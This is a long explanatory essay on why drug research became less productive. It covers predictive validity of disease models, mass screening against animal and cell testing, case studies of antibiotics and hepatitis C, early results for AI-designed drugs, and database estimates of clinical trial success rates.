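Suppose that 12% of a company's projects would succeed and it can fund a third of them. Choosing at random gives a success rate of 12%. If the correlation between the committee's ratings and the projects' true quality is 0.3, the rate rises to about 19%, and at 0.5 it rises to about 24%. A perfect committee would fund every project that would succeed, for a rate of 36%. These gains are worthwhile, but far too small to be noticeable against an 80-fold decline in research productivity.

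### The committee as a decision tool

Scannell and colleagues treat a management committee as a decision tool with its own predictive validity, because it scores projects, continues some and drops others. They argue that the information a committee receives limits how well it can choose, and that the committee can fall far below that limit if it is careless or biased, or asks for the wrong information.

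If everything a committee knows about a project comes from tests that together have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, discussion cannot produce a ranking with a higher correlation. Real committees also use their evidence imperfectly. If the committee's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with the ranking the evidence supports, and otherwise differs from it only by noise, its correlation with true quality is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28.

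The company could then hire better analysts, ban project champions and make the committee flawless, which would raise the correlation from 0.28 to 0.4. Or it could leave the committee as it is and improve the tests from 0.4 to 0.6, which would raise the correlation to 0.42. The two changes help about equally in this example, but once the committee is flawless, only better tests can raise the correlation further.

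This is probably the best available explanation of how portfolio management could have improved how companies make decisions without producing many more drugs. Independent valuations and alternative plans stop people from distorting the evidence, but they don't help when a drug works in mice and not in patients.

Committees often don't know how good their evidence is. The 2022 paper describes, from first-hand experience, major funding decisions in which the documents contained no information about whether the tests predicted anything in people. It also cites a review of 28 investigator's brochures, the documents that brief doctors before a Phase I trial. Fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives. Scannell and Bosley suspect that large organisations favour throughput partly because it is easy to measure and report to senior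 managers, while predictive validity is "an educated guess at best".

Scannell and colleagues also estimated the financial value of better evidence. They treated everything a company does before Phase I as a single decision tool and fed the results into a financial model based on Paul and colleagues' figures. Raising the tool's correlation by 0.1 could be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters Phase I. In one of their cases, the gain was nearly as large as the gain from doubling the profit on every drug the company sold. For comparison, getting a candidate to Phase I costs about $100 million, including the cost of failures.

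The 3.3-fold limit is compatible with such large sums because it starts from the industry's actual record, in which about 12% of the molecules entering Phase I reach the market, while the financial model covers cases where fewer than 1% do. Perfect tests could raise the 12% share about 8.5-fold, but the cost per drug would fall by less because every successful drug would still need late trials. A decline in predictive validity could thus explain why faster screening failed to deliver more good candidates, but not, by itself, why a successful drug costs at least 24 times as much to develop as one did in 1950. The decline may have contributed to that increase indirectly, since companies that pick weaker drugs need larger trials to prove that the drugs work.

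### Good disease models retire themselves

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that predictive validity could fall while biology advanced because companies stopped using the best disease models. A model that predicts well leads companies to good drugs. The better-than-the-Beatles problem then drives companies away from the disease, and they stop using the model. When a model predicts badly, the disease remains uncured, and researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better.

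A good model can fall out of use once it has led to effective drugs. Animal tests of stomach acid secretion led to the two classes of ulcer drug, and companies now have little reason to run those tests. By contrast, companies went on using cancer cell lines that were poor models of most cancers. For decades, researchers tested drugs on fast-growing cells in dishes and in mice, and the resulting drugs worked well mainly in the few cancers that grow like that, such as childhood leukaemias.

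Curing the diseases with the best models could lower the average correlation of those that remain, even if no one does worse science. If nine diseases have models with correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the average is 0.5. If companies cure the three diseases with the best models, the average for the remaining six is 0.35. In the example with 10,000 candidates, a drop of 0.1 in correlation was enough to cancel a 40-fold increase in throughput.

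The hypothesis makes the low-hanging-fruit explanation less circular. If the low-hanging fruit are diseases with predictive models, one can in principle judge how easy it is to find a drug for a disease without knowing when one was found.

There is some evidence that drug research became less productive because its models became worse at predicting which drugs work in patients. Scannell and colleagues point to an analysis by Shih and colleagues of about 15,000 combinations of drug mechanism and disease, in which acid-blocking drugs had very high success rates and cancer drugs very low ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because once one acid blocker has worked in patients, the next company knows that the mechanism works in people, and its drug will probably succeed however good or bad the animal model is. Stronger support comes from diseases where a new model preceded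 the drugs, as happened with hepatitis C, and from the rise in approvals for rare genetic diseases after 2010. But nobody has measured the average predictive validity of the industry's models in 1960 and in 2010, so its decline remains a plausible guess.

If the hypothesis is right, the remedy is to build new models for the diseases that lack them, but companies have a weak incentive to do that. A company can patent a molecule and keep most of the profit, whereas a better disease model soon helps its rivals, who can read the published trial results or hire the staff. As evidence, Scannell and colleagues note that in March 2022 the ten largest contract research companies were together worth only about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies. This is weak evidence, because much of what contract research companies sell is routine trial work rather than new models, but the argument about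 incentives doesn't depend on it.

A portfolio manager can still use the idea by favoring diseases where the tests are good. Ordinary risk-adjusted valuation would favor them automatically if its success rates reflected the quality of the tests. Scannell complains that they usually don't, because analysts apply average rates for each phase.

### How far to trust the model

The bell curve is a convenient assumption, but it is hard to check at the extremes, where data are thinnest. The results for throughput depend on these extremes, because they concern the best candidate in 10,000 or in a million. A compound may score very highly because it interferes with the test, in which case screening more compounds mostly finds more of these. But if a few candidates are far better than a bell curve allows and also stand out clearly in the test, high throughput is worth more than the model implies. Scannell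 and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions and got results that were often similar and sometimes different. Quality still mattered more than quantity, but the exact equivalence between a 0.1 increase in correlation and a tenfold increase in throughput depends on how accurate the assumed curve is.

A bigger difficulty is that almost nobody can measure the correlations. Measuring them would require giving people a representative sample of candidates, including those that failed the test, which would be unethical and prohibitively expensive. Even if this were done, reliably telling a tool with a correlation of 0.5 from one with 0.6 would take about 760 candidates for each tool, and by Scannell's count there are only about 1,500 approved drugs in the world.

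A company's own records are misleading too, because they cover only the candidates it selected. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later results across all candidates, and the company develops only the top-scoring tenth, the correlation within that group will be about 0.23. A manager who looked back at past projects could conclude that a good test was nearly worthless and replace it with a worse one.

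Scannell and colleagues propose structured judgement instead. Experts would define in advance what a good model of a disease should reproduce, score the available models against that, and state their estimate of the correlation with a margin of error. For Alzheimer's disease they expect this to take one expert several weeks, and then a week or two for each animal model, which is trivial next to the cost of a trial. Where enough drugs have already gone into people, as with drugs that damage the liver, researchers can also run known good and bad drugs through a test and see how it ranks them. (Scannell sells advice to companies that make disease models, and some of the other authors own shares in firms that sell research services.)

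One of their own examples shows how hard it is to judge a tool in advance. Fast-MAS, a programme funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, set out to find a treatment for anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things. Its scientists decided what evidence would be convincing before they looked for a drug. In about 90 patients, the drug they chose, aticaprant, moved a brain-scan measure of response to reward towards normal. Janssen took it into larger trials for depression, but its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, abandoned the late trials in 2025 because the drug did not work well enough. One failure is weak evidence against the approach, since most drugs fail, but the brain measure was a poor guide to whether patients would get better, even though it had been carefully chosen.

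The model is also least informative about the decisions that portfolio committees spend the most money on. Scannell and colleagues limit it to searches in which fewer than about 10% of candidates are good, which covers discovery and animal testing but not later human trials. About 70% of drugs pass Phase III, so even choosing perfectly among drugs ready for Phase III could raise that rate only 1.4-fold. Clinical trials account for more than 60% of a drug's out-of-pocket cost. But scientists settle most of what determines the result before a committee authorises the largest trials, by choosing a target, a molecule and the tests to put it through.

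## Mass screening compared with other ways of finding drugs

During the 1990s, large drug companies replaced much of their slow testing in animals with fast testing on isolated proteins. If predictive validity matters as much as Scannell and Bosley's model implies, the change may have been a serious mistake.

Before about 1990, a typical project team made around 1,000 compounds over five years. Biologists tested each one for many properties, often in live animals, and the chemists used the results to decide what to make next. With an automated screen, a company can test about a million compounds against one target protein, but it learns only whether each compound acts on that protein in a plastic well. It later tests far fewer compounds to find out whether they reach the right tissue, poison the liver or have any effect on the disease.

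Mass screening tests a whole library of compounds against a protein thought to cause a disease, on the reasoning that the best compound should help patients. This works only if the protein matters in people and the test in the well predicts a compound's effect in the body well enough. Testing more compounds makes neither more likely. In 2012, Scannell and colleagues proposed that too much faith in this approach, which they called the basic research–brute force bias, was one of four causes of the decline in drug research productivity.

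*The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) reports that DNA sequencing became about ten billion times more efficient and X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of proteins, about 10,000 times. Yet according to the 2012 paper, a small molecule entering human trials was about as likely to pass them as one 50 years earlier. This flat success rate could mean that the new tools did little to pick better candidates, or that they helped a good deal while companies moved to harder diseases.

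Scannell and Bosley suspected that mass screening also appealed to managers because throughput is easy to measure and report. Nobody would know for ten years or more whether the hits helped patients. Scannell and colleagues suspect that companies sometimes traded validity, which they couldn't measure, for measurable gains in speed. Robots and large compound libraries also suited big companies, which could spread the cost over many projects.

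### Antibiotics: a few hundred dyes against ten million compounds

In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk, a bacteriologist at the German company Bayer, gave dyes to mice infected with streptococci and watched which mice survived. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, thinks Domagk tested no more than several hundred dyes. One dye protected the mice although it did nothing to the bacteria in a dish, and chemists developed it into Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. Bacteria in the gut split Prontosil and release the part that works, so a test in a dish would have missed it.

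Sixty years later, companies tried something very different. Scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome in 1995, which allowed companies to search all of a bacterium's genes for proteins it can't live without. Payne and colleagues (2007), in *Drugs for bad bugs*, describe how GSK did this for seven years. Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*, summarise the results:

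- GSK's scientists examined more than 300 bacterial genes and showed that 160 were essential.
- They ran 70 screens against the company's compound collection, and 16 of these gave hits.
- Five screens led to a lead compound, and by 2007 GSK was still pursuing only one series of compounds.

Vallance (2014) puts the industry's average rate of finding leads across all diseases at 80%. At that rate GSK would have had 56 leads instead of five. Other companies did no better. Scannell and colleagues cite a count of more than 125 antibacterial screens, run by 34 companies, that produced no credible drug candidate. Altogether the industry screened about ten million compounds.

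Lewis finds it peculiar that a few hundred dyes yielded a drug and ten million compounds yielded nothing. Scannell and colleagues reply that this is what we should expect if Domagk's mice predicted results in patients much better than tests on isolated proteins do. Suppose that one compound in 1,000 is good enough, and that the correlation with results in people is 0.8 for mice and 0.2 for isolated proteins. The best of 200 compounds tested in mice then has about a 9% chance of being good, and the best of ten million tested on proteins has about a 2% chance. The two chances would be equal if the correlation for proteins were about 0.35. Nobody has measured either correlation, so a low correlation could explain why the larger search failed, but this calculation can't establish that it did.

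The protein tests probably had low validity, because bacteria have membranes that keep chemicals out and pumps that expel those that get in, and an isolated protein has neither. A compound could score well against the protein but never reach it in a living cell. A compound that cured Domagk's mice had already got past these defences.

The way GSK chose its targets may have hurt too. It looked for single proteins that bacteria can't survive without, but many of the best antibiotics block several proteins at once. Penicillin and its relatives act on a family of proteins, and bacteria can survive the loss of several members, so GSK's rule would have passed over penicillin's targets. Hopkins and colleagues point out that searches for single essential targets failed to rediscover many of the targets of known antibiotics for this reason.

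### Was it the test or the chemistry?

A rival explanation in the review *Antibacterial Discovery* is that company libraries contained very little that resembled an antibiotic. Antibiotics are often large, complicated molecules that chemists struggle to make. Lewis adds that companies had filtered their libraries for compounds likely to work as pills, using rules that antibiotics often break. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that druglike molecules can act on only about 15% of the proteins an organism makes. By that estimate, GSK should have expected hits from only 10 or 11 of its 70 screens, so getting them from 16 was not a bad result.

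There is little sign that screens on live bacteria did much better than screens on isolated proteins, as they should have if isolated proteins had been the main problem. Vallance reports that Pfizer ran 62 screens, some on proteins and some on whole bacteria, and found four leads, a rate of 6.5% against GSK's 7%. The whole-cell screens could have had a high success rate only if there were very few of them. GSK later tested about 1.7 million compounds on live *Shigella*, which causes severe diarrhoea. In *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections*, GSK's scientists recommend an existing antibiotic.

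Bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug approved in 2012, is better evidence for whole-cell testing. Janssen found it by screening a commercial library against a live, fast-growing relative of the tuberculosis bacterium, and Lewis calls it the first antibiotic to come from high-throughput screening. But it works only against tuberculosis and closely related bacteria. GSK wanted a drug that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder to find.

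The older way of finding antibiotics had also become less productive before companies abandoned it. In the 1940s Selman Waksman tested soil microbes by growing them with a live test bacterium and looking for patches where the bacterium failed to grow. Companies copied this method and found most of the major classes of antibiotic with it in about 20 years. After that they kept rediscovering the same compounds, which is why they turned to genomics. The test was as valid as ever, so worse tests can't explain this part of the decline.

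Most likely, both the test and the chemistry were at fault. Lewis suspects that each successive improvement to screening threw away some good compounds. For example, a standard check for "nuisance" compounds would reject metronidazole, a useful antibiotic that damages many parts of a bacterium at once.

Domagk's method can't be repeated on a modern scale, because nobody can test ten million compounds in mice. Lewis's group tried a compromise, infecting tiny worms that fit into the wells of a screening plate and looking for compounds that cured them. Some of the hits, like Domagk's dye, had no effect on bacteria in a dish.

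### The hepatitis C replicon

Hepatitis C is a cleaner case because the disease stayed the same while the test changed. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but couldn't get it to grow reliably in cells, and they often had trouble telling newly made viral RNA from the RNA they had added. They could test compounds on isolated viral proteins, but according to Scannell and colleagues, such tests tend to predict much less than tests in cells about how well an antiviral drug will work in patients.

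The virologists Ralf Bartenschlager and Charles Rice worked on the problem for more than a decade, according to the Lasker Foundation, which gave them a medical prize in 2016. In 1999 Bartenschlager's group reported the replicon, a shortened viral genome that copies itself inside human liver cells. It lacks the genes for the virus's outer structure but keeps those for the copying machinery. Some versions also carry a gene for the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, so researchers can measure the amount of copying from the light.

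A replicon resembles the real infection less than a whole virus would, but it gives a strong, repeatable signal about the part of the infection that the drugs had to stop. Scannell and colleagues say that replicons were critical for discovering most of the first direct-acting hepatitis C drugs and for developing all of them. Those drugs are pills that cure most patients quickly, and they replaced a harsh treatment that often failed.

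Bristol-Myers Squibb's daclatasvir came from a mass screen. According to *HCV Drug Resistance Challenges in Japan*, the company's scientists tested over a million compounds on replicon cells and found one that weakly slowed the copying. It didn't block any of the viral enzymes they knew about. *Reporter Replicons for Antiviral Drug Discovery against Positive Single-Stranded RNA Viruses* describes how they grew replicons that resisted the compound and traced the resistance to mutations in a protein called NS5A. This protein has no known enzyme activity, so an ordinary enzyme test would have had nothing to measure. The drug they developed from the compound, after much further chemistry, cut the virus in patients' blood about 2,000-fold within a day of a single dose.

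Researchers found the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir by screening a million compounds, so hepatitis C is not evidence against mass screening. Testing that many compounds was worthwhile once they had a good test.

The replicon had limits, though. *HCV Replicon Systems* notes that ciluprevir, the first drug developed with a replicon, was less effective against two other strains of the virus than against the strain the replicon came from. *High-Throughput Screening and Rapid Inhibitor Triage* explains that for years companies could only pursue the parts of the viral life cycle that a model reproduced. The replicon also doesn't deserve all the credit, because chemists had already learned from HIV how to block similar viral enzymes. And hepatitis C is easier to model than Alzheimer's disease, because a hepatitis C drug mainly has to stop the virus from copying itself in liver cells, and no equally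 simple part of Alzheimer's can be reproduced in a dish.

### Where brute force worked

Even Lewis says that high-throughput screening has been very successful at finding hits against targets in human cells. A hit needs much more work before it can become a drug, but some of these searches did lead to drugs.

Maraviroc, an HIV drug, began with a mass screen at Pfizer in 1997, and the FDA approved it ten years later. Pfizer was looking for compounds that block CCR5, a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Geneticists had just discovered that people who inherit two broken copies of the CCR5 gene rarely catch HIV and are otherwise healthy. Pfizer therefore had strong evidence from people that the target was right before it tested any compounds. Vertex had a similar advantage with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug it found by screening about 228,000 compounds on cells. Faults in a single known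 protein cause the disease, and the cells carried a faulty human version of that protein.

Antibodies are the biggest success for the approach of choosing a target first. They bind very selectively, so they are less likely than small molecules to fail by acting on the wrong protein. The makers of adalimumab (Humira) searched a large library of antibody fragments for ones that bind TNF, a protein involved in inflammation. The FDA approved it in 2002, and it became the best-selling drug in the world. Here too the target was a fairly safe bet, because an earlier antibody, infliximab, had already relieved rheumatoid arthritis by blocking TNF. (Antibodies mostly can't get inside cells, which puts many targets out of reach.)

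These companies used brute force to solve a chemical problem after evidence from people had largely settled the biological one. Their successes are consistent with Scannell's argument, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that mass screening itself was the mistake.

### Where first-in-class drugs come from

Single cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so two groups of researchers tried counting instead. They looked at first-in-class drugs, the first to work by a new mechanism. David Swinney and Jason Anthony published their count in 2011, and Jörg Eder and colleagues published a longer one in 2014. Both compared target-based work with phenotypic screening, in which researchers test compounds on cells or animals and look for a useful effect without choosing a target first. Swinney and Anthony found that phenotypic screening had produced more of the drugs, and Eder and colleagues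 found the reverse. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* sets out the figures:

| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules from target-based work | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without a target | 28 | 33 |
| Biologics counted as target-based | 0 | 33 |

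Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Eder and colleagues attribute 78 drugs, or 70% of their total, to target-based work, but 33 of those are biologics, which Swinney and Anthony kept separate. Among small molecules, the target-based share is 58%.

The definitions also differ. Eder and colleagues reserve "phenotypic screening" for testing large numbers of compounds without a target in mind, and only eight drugs qualify. They put the other 25 in a separate group, in which chemists started from a compound whose useful effects they already knew. Swinney and Anthony's 28 phenotypic drugs include many of this kind. The two groups combined are the relevant evidence on whether testing on cells and animals beats testing on proteins, while the eight alone are the relevant evidence on whether to build a large new phenotypic screening department.

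The result also depends on which years are counted. If both groups sorted the earlier small molecules in the same way, the five years after 2008 added 28 target-based drugs and only five others. Target-based drugs took about 20 years to reach the market and the others about 25, so many of the drugs approved by 2008 date from before target-based work was common, and Swinney and Anthony's count partly reflects research in the 1980s.

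Neither group counted the projects that failed, so we can't tell from their shares of approvals which method was more efficient. If 80% of small-molecule projects, including the failures, were target-based, then the other 20% produced 42% of Eder and colleagues' small-molecule drugs, and each was nearly three times as likely to succeed as a target-based project. If only 40% were target-based, each of the other projects was about half as likely to succeed. At 58%, the two kinds of project were equally likely to succeed. Swinney and Anthony believed that the industry had concentrated on target-based work during this period. If so, even Eder and colleagues' figures may be evidence that the older methods were more efficient. Nobody has reliable figures for how companies divided their projects in the 1980s and 1990s.

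First-in-class drugs are also a minority, making up 75 of the 259 new drugs in Swinney and Anthony's sample. Target-based work did better among the drugs that followed them, as one would expect once others had shown that the target matters.

### Comparing one decade with another

Prontosil is famous because it worked, while hardly anyone remembers the other chemists of the time who tested compounds in infected animals and found nothing useful. A fair comparison would include all the animal screening of the 1930s, all the target-based screening of the 1990s, and the money spent on each, but nobody seems to have the records to make it.

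Domagk also had an easier job. No good drug for streptococcal infections existed, and Prontosil reached patients by 1936. GSK had to improve on 60 years of antibiotics and satisfy a modern regulator. Comparing two dates cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from the tests and how much from better existing drugs, stricter rules or the loss of easy discoveries.

The old tests were not necessarily valid just because they used whole animals. Scannell and colleagues cite a 2007 review of stroke research that counted at least 883 drug candidates with some sign of benefit in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people, and only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked. In studies of tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, scientists typically gave animals the first dose ten minutes after the stroke and people the first dose five hours after. White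 matter makes up about half of the human brain but less than a tenth of a rat's. Many of the animal experiments were also too small, or the people judging the results knew which animals had received the drug.

Some of the most productive early research used no real animal model. Scannell and Singh say that every major class of antidepressant came from giving compounds to people and noticing the effects. Today's ethical standards rule this out, so better management would not restore that part of the old productivity.

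### AI-designed drugs

AI-designed drugs offer a way to test the same argument without comparing different eras. A company can use AI to design and sort molecules faster, which is another gain in throughput. It can also use AI to pick better targets or predict what a drug will do in people, which would be a gain in validity. Better chemistry should mainly improve Phase I results, and better choice of targets should mainly improve Phase II results.

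*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) gives an early count. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023, 21 succeeded, or 88%, compared with Paul and colleagues' figure of 54% for ordinary drugs. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded, close to the 34% for ordinary drugs. This is what one would expect if AI had improved the chemistry but left the biology largely unchanged.

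The Phase I figure is impressive even for a small sample, although companies may have chosen unusually safe targets for their first AI projects. The Phase II figure is very imprecise because, with four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. About 70 drugs would have to finish Phase II to distinguish a true rate of 50% from the historical 34% with reasonable confidence.

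A higher Phase I success rate alone would improve research efficiency only modestly. If the rate rose from 54% to 88% and nothing else changed, Paul and colleagues' estimate of the cost per drug would fall from $873 million to about $716 million. This 1.2-fold gain in efficiency would reverse two to three years of the decline described by Eroom's law. Faster and cheaper drug design would add to the gain, but work before the first human trial accounts for only about a third of the cost.

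Individual results through 2025 went both ways:

- **Rentosertib**, from Insilico Medicine, is the most interesting success, because the company used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. In a 2025 trial of 71 people with a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. There were fewer than 20 patients in each group, and the margins of error overlap.
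- **REC-994**, from Recursion, came from computer analysis of images of diseased cells. The company dropped it in 2025 after longer follow-up of patients with a disease of the brain's blood vessels failed to confirm early signs of benefit.
- **BEN-2293**, from BenevolentAI, was safe but didn't relieve eczema in a Phase II trial in 2023.
- **Zasocitinib**, which Nimbus and Schrödinger designed with physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in two Phase III psoriasis trials that Takeda reported in December 2025. An approved drug already worked on the same target, so this was a success for computer-aided chemistry and says little about choosing targets.

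Scannell is sceptical about much of this work. In the 2025 article with Singh, he argues that some early AI companies automated bad disease models, which they chose because the models suited machine learning rather than because they resembled human disease. Speeding up a poor model produces false positives more quickly, and these then fail in expensive trials in patients. In the OECD essay, Scannell says that the data for many poorly treated diseases are too bad to train a reliable system, since they come from the same models that failed to find good drugs. He expected AI to help with chemistry but to have a modest near-term effect on the industry's overall productivity.

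The trial results up to 2025 fit that forecast fairly well, but they can't test it properly. If AI had only produced false positives faster, Phase II success rates should have fallen, and there is no clear sign that they did. The drugs in those trials also came from AI from about 2015 to 2021, which was far weaker than today's. A system that could predict human responses from human data would be a more valid test of drug candidates, and Scannell's own argument implies that it would be extremely valuable. At the usual pace of animal tests and early trials, Phase II results for drugs designed with 2026 AI systems will arrive around 2031.

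## What records of thousands of drug projects show about success and failure

Several firms sell databases that try to record every drug project, including the failures that histories of famous drugs leave out. Researchers have used these databases to work out whether drug candidates fail more often than they used to and what the successful ones have in common.

### How to count a success

Early researchers got their data by sending questionnaires to companies, while today's databases combine trial registries with press releases, financial reports and analysts' notes. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used 406,038 database entries on 185,994 trials between January 2000 and October 2015. It counts "paths", each of which follows one sponsor's work on one drug for one disease, so a drug that a sponsor is testing against five cancers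 counts as five paths.

Companies often stop work on a drug without announcing it. Wong and colleagues therefore counted a drug as a failure if it had not advanced to the next stage within 360 days of its last Phase I trial, 540 days of its last Phase II trial or 900 days of its last Phase III trial.

Missing records are a bigger problem, and researchers handle them in two ways. In the phase-by-phase method, they calculate the share of drugs recorded in each phase that moved on to the next, then multiply the shares. In the path-by-path method, they assume that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II, even if the database has no Phase II record for it. Suppose that 100 drugs enter Phase II and 40 go on to Phase III, but the Phase II records of 20 of those 40 are missing. The Phase II success rate is then 25% by the phase-by-phase method (20 of 80 drugs) and 40% by the path-by-path method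 (40 of 100).

In Wong and colleagues' data, the chance of getting from Phase I to approval is 13.8% path by path and 6.9% phase by phase. (The phase rates in their table multiply to 8.7%, so the 6.9% may be a slip, but the gap is wide either way.)

The path method has biases too. It restores missing successes but not missing failures, since a drug that failed in an unrecorded Phase I trial does not appear in the records. This pushes the rate up. The method also leaves out drugs that are still in trials but keeps drugs of the same age that have already failed, which pushes the rate down. Multiplying the path-by-path rates for the three phases should reduce the second bias, and it gives 23%. The same records can therefore give rates from about 7% to 23%.

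The success rate also rises if researchers count only each drug's lead indication, the disease in which it got furthest in development. Calculated path by path, the rate rises from 13.8% to 21.6% for all drugs and from 3.4% to 11.4% for cancer drugs. The lower figures are better for deciding whether to test a drug in one more disease, and the higher ones for estimating the cost of a new drug.

### Did candidates start failing more often?

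Ismail Kola and John Landis published the best-known early estimate in 2004, using figures from ten large American and European companies. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2010) and Michael Hay and colleagues (2014) drew on more companies, and the trade group BIO extended Hay's series in 2016.

| Source | Sample | Years | Phase I to approval, all diseases | Lead indication only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
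| Kola and Landis | 10 companies | 1991–2000 | 11% | – |
| DiMasi and colleagues (2010) | 1,316 drugs, 50 companies | 1993–2009 | – | 19.0% |
| Hay and colleagues | 4,451 drugs, 835 companies | 2003–2011 | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| BIO | 7,455 programmes, 1,103 companies | 2006–2015 | 9.6% | – |
| Wong and colleagues, path by path | 15,102 drugs, 5,764 companies | 2000–2015 | 13.8% | 21.6% |

These figures can't establish a trend because the sources differ too much. Another count of 1,055 drugs from the ten largest American companies between 1989 and 2002 gave a success rate of 19%, while Kola and Landis reported 11% for nearly the same years.

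Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, looked further back by collecting 60 published estimates from 25 studies. ("NAMs" are new approach methodologies, ways of testing drugs without animals.) They averaged the failure rates by decade, which gives these success rates:

| | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Phase I drugs approved | 10.3% | 19.2% | 20.5% | 11.9% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
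| Number of estimates | 14 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 8 |

Several of the authors work for groups that oppose animal testing. This may have influenced how they explain the failures, but it can hardly have affected the published rates they averaged. The table is least reliable for the early decades, because those estimates come from surveys that seldom covered more than 300 drugs. One estimate of the success rate at American companies in 1963–1966 is below 2%.

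Wong and colleagues found that the phase-by-phase success rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then rose. Their figure for 2015 is too high, because many drugs had not yet had time to fail. Part of the earlier fall may come from better records, because a 2007 law made companies register their trials in the United States, which made failures harder to hide.

*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) also reports a recovery. The study followed 50,150 projects from 1990 to 2017 and counted a project as a failure if it did not reach the next phase within four years. Failure rates fell after 2010 in animal testing, Phase I and Phase II, but stayed above 1990s levels in the clinical phases. The fall in Phase III was too small to distinguish from chance.

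Most of this improvement happened at biotechnology companies. Between 2000–2009 and 2010–2013, their failure rate fell from 82% to 77% in Phase II and from 78% to 64% in Phase III. At established pharmaceutical companies, the rate rose from 78% to 79% in Phase II and from 64% to 66% in Phase III. Like the approval counts, these figures are evidence that portfolio management at large companies did not cause the recovery.

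Later estimates of success rates are lower. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* gives 9.1% for biologics and 5.7% for new small molecules, both below BIO's earlier average of 9.6%. The most recent estimate, in MedPath's *Biopharma Clinical Success Rates Drop to 6.7% Amid Evolving R&D Landscape*, is 6.7%, about a third below Hay's 10.4%. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* attributes the decline to harder biology and crowded fields, and reports that Phase III success has also dipped.

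Other recent measures look better. The IQVIA Institute, part of a firm that sells data and trial services, reported higher Phase III success in 2024. Roland (2026) says in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) shows the average success rate of single trials rising from 31% to 42%. However, it includes only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, and choosing diseases by their successes inflates the average.

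Success rates probably fell by about half between the 1980s and the early 2010s. Some companies then improved for a few years, but nobody has shown a lasting recovery across the industry.

### How much of the cost this explains

Eroom's law implies that the number of new drugs per billion dollars fell 32-fold from 1965 to 2010. Decade averages show nearly the same success rate in human trials at the start and end of that period, and in Paul and colleagues' cost model, halving the success rate less than doubles the cost per drug. Attrition in human trials therefore explains at most a 1.1-fold rise in cost over the whole period. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the success rate doubled, which should have made drugs cheaper, yet research efficiency fell nearly fivefold. From 1985 to 2010, the success rate fell 2.2-fold and efficiency fell about sevenfold, so attrition could account for just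 over one of the nearly three halvings of efficiency in those years.

These rates exclude failures before human trials, but those failures can't explain the rest of the rise in cost either. Discovery and animal work make up about a third of the out-of-pocket cost of a new drug, so removing all of it would cut the cost only 1.5-fold. Most of the rise must come from what companies spend on each candidate, as the cost model also implied.

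Companies got better at choosing drugs in at least one respect, even though their overall success rate did not visibly improve. Kola and Landis found that poor absorption and similar problems caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% in 2000, because companies had learned to test for these problems in the laboratory. But a drug that the body absorbs well can still fail because it doesn't help patients.

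Companies may also respond to better tests by taking on harder diseases, which would keep the success rate low. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), a reply to a critic of the synthesis by Filipova and colleagues, disputes that attrition is mainly the result of such economic choices. It points out that biological problems, chiefly lack of benefit and poor safety, account for about 77% of reported failures. This doesn't settle the argument, because a company that chose harder diseases would also see its drugs fail for biological reasons.

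### Which diseases and patients

Success rates differ far more between fields than between decades. In Wong and colleagues' data, they range from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infections.

Trials that use a biomarker, such as a mutation in a tumour, to select patients also succeed more often. The phase-by-phase rate is 10.3% with such selection and 5.5% without it. For cancer, the rates are 10.7% and 1.6%. Adding a biomarker to any trial would not necessarily help, because researchers can select patients this way only when they know something about why the drug should work. The advantage also disappears once the comparison includes trials that were still evaluating new biomarkers.

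The evidence on rare diseases conflicts. BIO found a 25.3% success rate for them, well above its average, while Wong and colleagues found 6.2%, well below theirs. BIO left out rare cancers, but even with cancer drugs excluded, Wong and colleagues' rate for rare diseases is only 13.6%, compared with 20.9% for all non-cancer drugs. This conflict weakens the idea that companies recovered after 2010 by moving to rare diseases with better odds.

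### Mechanisms that always worked and mechanisms that never did

Shih and colleagues grouped 22,587 projects from 1996 to 2016 by what the drug does in the body and which disease it is for. This gave 15,101 pairs of mechanism and disease. At least one drug had reached an application for approval in 2,414 of these pairs. Every finished project had failed in another 8,066, and the rest had no results yet.

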